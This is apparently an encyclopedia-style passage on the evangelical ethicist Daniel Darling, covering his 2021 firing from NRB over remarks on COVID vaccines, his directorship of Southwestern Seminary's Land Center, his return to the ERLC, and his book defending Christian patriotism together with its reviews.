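Russell Moore, Darling's former employer at the ERLC, called the decision "insanity" and "inexcusable". Joshua Wester, who then worked on Christian ethics at the ERLC, described Miller's statement as an "embarrassing obfuscation". The writer David French was dismayed that a large evangelical ministry had fired a man for explaining on television why he got vaccinated during a deadly pandemic. On *Morning Joe*, co-host Willie Geist called the firing an outrage.

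Some evangelicals made the weaker complaint that NRB had betrayed its defence of free speech. NRB campaigns for broadcasters' rights against governments and media companies. That does not oblige it to let its spokesman take a public position that its chief executive has ruled out. A spokesman is paid to give the organisation's view, and viewers could not easily tell when Darling was speaking only for himself.

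A blogger who had doubts about the vaccines' safety was one of the few commentators to take NRB's side, even in part. In Patheos' *Dan Darling and the Poisoned COVID Discourse* (2021), the blogger asked how Darling could have broken a neutrality rule without being insubordinate, and suggested that NRB might have worried about legal liability if it appeared to give medical advice. The blogger still disliked the rule, because it would also have silenced an employee with doubts. Miller never cited liability. He wrote that a chief executive could expect his employees "to help build coalitions, not fracture them", which is a reasonable expectation for the head of a membership association.

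NRB had a fair case for the rule and probably for a reprimand. Dismissal without severance looks harsh for a single mild interview, which Darling gave ten days after an instruction he remembered as informal. The case for dismissal would be stronger if he had set out to defy Miller. NRB asserted that he had, using the word "willful", but it has published no evidence of this, and Darling called the affair a misunderstanding among friends.

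Jacob Lupfer, a religion writer, blamed evangelical loyalty to Trump and faulted groups like NRB for deferring to donors and constituents who share it. In Religion News Service's *After Dan Darling, truthful evangelicals look unemployable* (2021), he wrote that NRB's leaders had reportedly faced "intense blowback" from donors and members over the broadcast. NRB had just come out of deficit and would have had reason to listen to them, but Lupfer did not say who had complained or how many. Darling told Green that the emails and calls he received were overwhelmingly supportive. That does not contradict Lupfer, because angry donors would more likely have written to Miller.

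Darling declined to join the attack on his former employer. In a second *USA Today* column, on 30 August, he wrote that he bore NRB "no animosity" and that Christians need not take part in cancel culture, according to The Christian Post's *NRB defends Dan Darling firing over vaccine comments*. He later told Braver Angels, a group that works to reduce political hostility between Americans, that many people had urged him to attack conservative evangelicals as backward and stupid. He disagreed with what NRB had done but did not want "to go that route". Lupfer had predicted that people like Darling were becoming unemployable in evangelical institutions, but by 25 October Southwestern Seminary had announced his next job.

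## The Land Center, the ERLC again and Christian patriotism, since 2021

In October 2021 Southwestern Seminary hired Darling to restart the Land Center, which had apparently been dormant for more than two years. The seminary had announced the centre in 2007, under its president Paige Patterson, and named it for Richard Land, then head of the ERLC. Baptist News Global reported at the time that the centre would research Christian morality and political action and study wider cultural questions. Patterson was honouring his allies in the conservative takeover of the SBC, and Land also appeared in one of the chapel's stained-glass windows.

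The centre may have had no director for its first five years. In 2021, Baptist News Global found no public record of one before August 2012, when Evan Lenow became associate director. He became director two years later. In *Seminary Spotlight*, Lenow (2018) described a busy programme, mostly about work and money. Speakers lectured over lunch to students and to a group of local lawyers and business leaders. One speaker, John Cortines, had once been so set on early retirement that his computer password was "retireat40", but he had come to see his earnings as something to manage for God and give away. The sociologist W. Bradford Wilcox gave three lectures on the economic and social effects of marriage. The ethicist Scott Rae led a summer retreat where professors looked for ways to teach the theology of work in their own subjects, and an Old Testament scholar prepared a lecture on the Book of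 Ruth.

The trustees fired Patterson in May 2018, amid allegations that he had mishandled reports of sexual abuse. Lenow left in July 2019, soon after the seminary named a new president, Adam Greenway, and nobody seems to have replaced him for 27 months. *The New York Times* described the centre as inactive since 2019, according to Religion & Politics' *Fired After Endorsing Vaccines, Evangelical Insider Takes a Leadership Role*. Patterson had founded the centre that Darling was now rebuilding. He may also have been the SBC leader who, according to Russell Moore's leaked letter, had objected to Darling's hiring at the ERLC. The letter did not name the leader, but Baptist Press and Religion News Service reported that it was Patterson.

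### Restarting the centre

Greenway announced the appointment on 25 October, and it took effect on 1 November. Darling also became assistant professor of faith and culture at Texas Baptist College. In the seminary's announcement, *Daniel Darling named director of Southwestern Seminary’s Land Center for Cultural Engagement*, Ashley Allen named his last job but did not mention how it had ended. Greenway came closer to addressing this three days later, when he introduced Darling's first chapel sermon. According to The Baptist Paper's *In new SWBTS role, Darling extols ‘power in the gathered church’* (2021), he praised Darling's tone and said that Christians should hold firm convictions but "cannot be jerks for Jesus" in public. Darling likewise told *The New York Times* that courage and civility are compatible and that tearing people down for sport is unhealthy.

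The sermon was on Acts 12, in which Herod attacks the early church and its members gather to pray. Darling argued that Christians need to meet in person because they are bodies as well as souls, and he urged churches to return to regular gatherings after COVID-19 had disrupted them. He had said something similar in 2018, when he recommended church services to people worn out by screens. He also told the students not to fret over a culture moving against Christianity.

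In April 2022 the seminary named an advisory board of 19 people, with Land as chair. Baptist Standard's *Advisory board named for Land Center at Southwestern* lists members who would have disagreed about Darling's old agency, the ERLC. Jack Graham is pastor of Prestonwood, which had withheld its gifts in 2017 over the ERLC's positions. Jenny Yang led advocacy at World Relief, an evangelical organisation that resettles refugees. J. B. Horton raised money for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Bob Roberts had co-founded a network for neighbours of different faiths. Trevin Wax, who had interviewed Darling about his early books, also joined. The mixture probably helped Darling with churches that had distrusted the ERLC under Moore.

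In Texas Baptist College's *Darling uses Scripture to guide teaching, responses to cultural issues*, Darling said the centre produces content, hosts events, conducts research and offers undergraduates a concentration in faith and culture, but he did not name any of the research. The centre organised a two-day colloquium with the ERLC and others on the image of God and what it means to be human in "a culture of death". Southern Baptist Texan's *The Image of God* lists speakers including the bioethicist John Kilner, the historian Thomas Kidd and Scott Rae, who had led Lenow's faculty retreat. The colloquium preceded a conference for teachers at Christian colleges. Lenow had concentrated on work and the economy, so the colloquium suggests that Darling brought the centre closer to his own main subject.

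His classes mix lectures with questions and answers. He wants to give students a biblical framework for moral decisions because they may face questions that nobody faces yet. Alayna Petty, a graduate of the college, recalled that he would discuss human dignity one day and the economy another, always returning to Bible verses. She said he also drew on his time as a pastor and his work in Washington.

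### Church engagement at the ERLC

Darling returned to the ERLC in 2025 as its church engagement strategist, while keeping both his jobs in Fort Worth. Brent Leatherwood, the agency's president, told the Biblical Recorder that engaging churches was the priority and that Darling would help build "this new part of our institution". Andrew Hébert, a Texas pastor, welcomed him as a trusted voice.

According to Christianity Today's *ERLC President Steps Down Amid Southern Baptist Discord* (2025), some pastors thought the ERLC had lost touch with the SBC's 47,000 congregations, and its loudest critics thought its positions on immigration and guns were becoming more liberal. Leatherwood's children had survived a school shooting in Nashville in 2023, and he had supported a state law to keep guns from people deemed a threat. In July 2024 he called Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race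 "a selfless act". The next day, the chairman of his board announced that Leatherwood had been fired, but the agency had to retract the announcement because the board had never formally voted.

Darling was well suited to address the complaint about distance because he was a former pastor who had spent years writing for other pastors. He could do much less about the other complaint, since a church that objects to the agency's position on guns will still object after a friendly visit. He also had very little time. In June 2025, 43 percent of voters at the SBC's annual meeting in Dallas voted to abolish the ERLC. Leatherwood resigned on 31 July without giving a specific reason. Hébert said the votes of the past couple of years showed that the agency had to rebuild trust.

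Two temporary leaders followed. The trustees unanimously elected Lenow, Darling's predecessor at the Land Center, on 13 April 2026, and he was due to take office on 1 June (Barkley, 2026, *ERLC trustees name Evan Lenow next president*).

Darling seems to have given up the strategist's job before then. Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Book Event* (2025), a notice for a talk on 20 October 2025, already described him as an ERLC research fellow. So did his faculty page at Texas Baptist College in June 2026, and neither mentioned the strategist's job. Such biographies often reuse the same text, so each is weak evidence, but Darling would have had little reason to leave out a job he still held. He remained on good terms with the agency, and Texas Baptist College's *Southwestern announces exhibit, luncheon plans for SBC annual meeting in Orlando* (2026) listed him as a panellist at an ERLC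 event on 8 June about America's 250th anniversary.

### In Defense of Christian Patriotism

That anniversary was also the occasion for Darling's most political book, *In Defense of Christian Patriotism* (2025). He wrote it partly for believers who suspect that loving a country is a form of idolatry, and partly against journalists who, he thinks, treat Christians in politics as a threat to democracy. His earlier book *Agents of Grace: How to Bridge Divides and Love as Jesus Loves*, which C.S. Lewis Institute's *Dan Darling* (2023) listed as his latest that November, was about the kind of division among Christians that he had lamented when he lost his job at NRB.

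Darling bases his case for patriotism on gratitude. In a passage that Nadya Williams quotes in her interview with him for Mere Orthodoxy, he writes that Christians should thank God for what they are given, including their home and community. He adds that they should love the country where God has put them because it is theirs to look after, even if it is not the best in the world. In *Daniel Darling’s Case for Evangelical Patriotism*, an interview with Chris Crawford for the group Interfaith America, he defined patriotism as love and gratitude for an inherited place, its people and its symbols, together with a desire to pass them on. He agrees with Theodore Roosevelt that patriotism does not require people to support every policy or overlook their country's injustices.

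Darling answers the charge of idolatry by arguing that people can love many things if they love them in the right order. Someone who loves God most can also love a country, just as they can love a family. He draws on Augustine, C. S. Lewis and G. K. Chesterton, and borrows the Catholic writer Richard John Neuhaus's description of well-ordered patriotism as a "species of discipleship". He admits that people can get the order wrong. But they can also love their families too much, and few Christians conclude that they should not love them at all.

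Darling is less convincing on Jeremiah, the prophet who told Jewish exiles to seek the welfare of Babylon. He says he does not see how anyone can do that for a country they despise. But the exiles had good reason to despise Babylon, which had taken them from their homes by force, and Jeremiah told them to seek its welfare because they would prosper if it did. The verse is a good argument for public service, which people can perform without much affection for their country.

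Gratitude for one's birthplace would give a Brazilian as much reason for patriotism as an American. Darling adds a second argument for his own country, that its founding ideals are good. He told Crawford that it is wrong to whitewash American history and equally wrong to tell it only as a story of oppression. He pointed out that Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King Jr. respected the founders and used their ideals to condemn slavery and segregation. He argues against abortion in the same way, citing the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal.

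But Darling goes too far in claiming that "every good social movement" in the country revered its founding documents. Some reformers felt more anger than gratitude. On 4 July 1854 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison publicly burned a copy of the Constitution because he thought it protected slavery. Douglass admired the founders, but in the speech Darling cites he also told his white audience that the Fourth of July was their holiday and not his.

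### The line against Christian nationalism

Darling thinks people use the term "Christian nationalism" much too loosely. He complained to Williams that they now apply it to a man who weeps at the national anthem and a politician who quotes a few Bible verses. He would reserve it for a small but influential group, mostly academics, who are dissatisfied with the Constitution and want something closer to theocracy. As a Baptist, he opposes them. He also opposes secularism, by which he means the attempt to drive Christianity out of public life, and he denies that a country has to choose between secularism and a state church.

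Darling objects to coercion because he believes people are made in the image of God. Before Jesus said to give Caesar what was Caesar's, he asked whose image was on the coin. Darling told Crawford that people bear God's image and not the state's, so a government may keep order but has no authority over conscience. He thinks Christians should bring their beliefs into public debate and try to persuade others, which treats them as capable of hearing an argument. In *The Dignity Revolution* he often struggled to get from equal worth to a particular policy, but here he needs only one more step, the claim that forcing people to believe something violates their dignity. The argument rules out compulsory religion but does not settle whether a government may favour Christianity in milder ways, such as official prayers that nobody has to join.

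He also thinks critics exaggerate the size of the movement. In Terry Mattingly's column *When it comes to 'religious liberty,' Southern Baptists are pro religious liberty*, he cited a study by Neighborly Faith, which works to improve evangelicals' relations with other religions. It found that 5 percent of Americans call themselves Christian nationalists and 11 percent count as adherents. The study defined the movement partly by its exclusion of people of non-Christian religions. Those figures support Darling's view that most religious conservatives are not Christian nationalists. They fit less well with his description of a cohort made up mostly of academics, since 11 percent of Americans is a much larger group.

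In the same column he noted that Franklin Roosevelt prayed publicly on D-Day for "religion and our civilization", and said such words would give people heart attacks today. He added that Barack Obama quoted scripture more often than George W. Bush. These are fair examples of how religious language used to be ordinary in American politics, among Democrats as well as Republicans.

### More politics, at home and locally

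Darling wants Christians to be more involved in politics. He told Williams that few believers are politically active and that many evangelicals do not vote. He believes Christians who love their neighbours should try to put good policies in place for them, though not everyone has to run for office or post opinions online. He thinks regular churchgoers are especially suited to politics because people who expect another world will not treat it as the most important thing. He says that when they withdraw, what replaces them is worse "on all sides".

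Many politically active Christians do treat politics as the most important thing, so Darling limits his claim to people who attend church and practise their faith. Rachel Ferguson, a professor of business ethics, noted in her Christianity Today review, *You Can Be a Christian and a Patriot* (2025), that a large share of self-described evangelicals do not attend church, and that Darling condemns this solitary kind of faith. The restriction makes his claim more plausible, but it would take research to establish whether regular attendance makes people calmer or fairer in politics, and in these interviews he offers only his own impression.

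The second half of the book is about family, church, education and community. Darling wants readers to begin close to home, and the last chapter is about saving America "from our backyard". *Activist Faith*, which he co-wrote, had also suggested work that Christians could do outside politics, but he now urges them to take part in politics as well.

Crawford asked him how people can love a country governed by a man they hate, a question the columnist Ross Douthat had raised when writing about political violence. Darling answered that Americans are lucky to be able to have the debate, since some countries make it a crime to disagree with the leader. He said Christians may dislike a president and work to remove him at an election, and can take comfort from the belief that God allows every ruler only a limited time. He also said people of all parties should denounce political violence without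 exception.

Darling was less generous when Williams asked why some people consider Christianity dangerous. He blamed secularism, the New Atheists, a progressive movement that had taken up "cultural Marxism", and spiritual warfare. He left out the simpler reason that some critics object to particular laws Christians support. A woman who wants an abortion, for example, may oppose Darling's politics without objecting to his religion.

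### Reviews of the patriotism book

Ferguson liked the book and called Darling an imaginative conservative, the writer Russell Kirk's phrase for someone with a deep gratitude for the American tradition. In her account, a nationalist claims that his own people are superior, while a patriot accepts that others can love their countries too. Darling's example is Jonah, who loved Israel and was angry when God spared its enemies in Nineveh. Her distinction between patriotism and nationalism is separate from the one Darling gave Williams, which concerned theocracy. An American could despise foreigners and still defend freedom of religion, or want a state church and wish other nations well.

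She also listed objections other readers might raise. Libertarians may say that urging people to vote does not strengthen their weak incentive to become informed, since one vote almost never decides an election. Libertarians and progressives may doubt that governments will respect a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate action abroad when arms companies profit from war. Old-fashioned liberals may point out that conservatives praise the civil rights movement now, but many would not support it when it mattered.

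Ferguson considered these objections fair, but replied that citizens still have to settle elections by voting, and that leaving some part of the world can create a dangerous vacuum. On civil rights, she wrote that Darling readily admits conservatives had a lesson to learn. This matters for his argument because, if most people who loved the country's ideals failed to see that segregation violated them, patriotism alone doesn't make people notice injustice, and they also need to listen to those suffering it.

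Tim Milosch, a political scientist at Biola University, was more enthusiastic. In *An Affirmative Case for Christian Patriotism* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), he praised Darling's attention to local life, which he thought most books on Christian politics neglect. He compared Darling favourably with the theologian Richard Mouw, whose *How to Be a Patriotic Christian* spends more time on the country's failings. According to Milosch, Darling does not make acknowledging those failings a condition of proper patriotism. Milosch also said Darling thinks American Christians are in more danger of leaving public life out of shame than of idolising their country. His one reservation was that Darling might have criticised the lack of useful material on Christian conservatism more fully.

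Darling's remarks to Crawford sound more balanced than this, since he called whitewashing history and fixating on oppression equal dangers. The two positions are compatible if gratitude comes first and honesty about the past follows soon after. A reader whose grandparents could not vote in Mississippi might reasonably want the honesty first. Neither reviewer made that argument. Both were sympathetic to Darling's politics, and the progressive objections appear only in Ferguson's summary.

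### Everyday ethics, columns and AI

Darling's next book, *Biblical Wisdom for Everyday Life* (2026), is a short guide to ethics for ordinary Christians. Published by B&H Publishing, it is meant to give answers where scripture is clear and "wisdom", or applied biblical knowledge, where scripture is not specific. A review on Tim Challies's blog recommended it especially for teenagers and young adults. The reviewer accepted that 160 pages could not cover every angle, and noted that Darling suggests further reading for people who want more than a basic answer.

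The book covers 11 issues: abortion, cohabitation, gay marriage, divorce and remarriage, transgenderism, birth control and artificial reproduction, work, war, gambling, drugs, and euthanasia. AI is not one of them, although Darling had asked in 2018 how it was affecting work and people's humanity.

His columns for the Christian magazine WORLD are mostly about politics, the church and the news media. They include pieces on partisan politics in the pulpit, America's promises to its Afghan allies and the media's treatment of the Hunter Biden story. The published record since 2021 contains little about his views on AI and no developed answer to the questions he raised in 2018.
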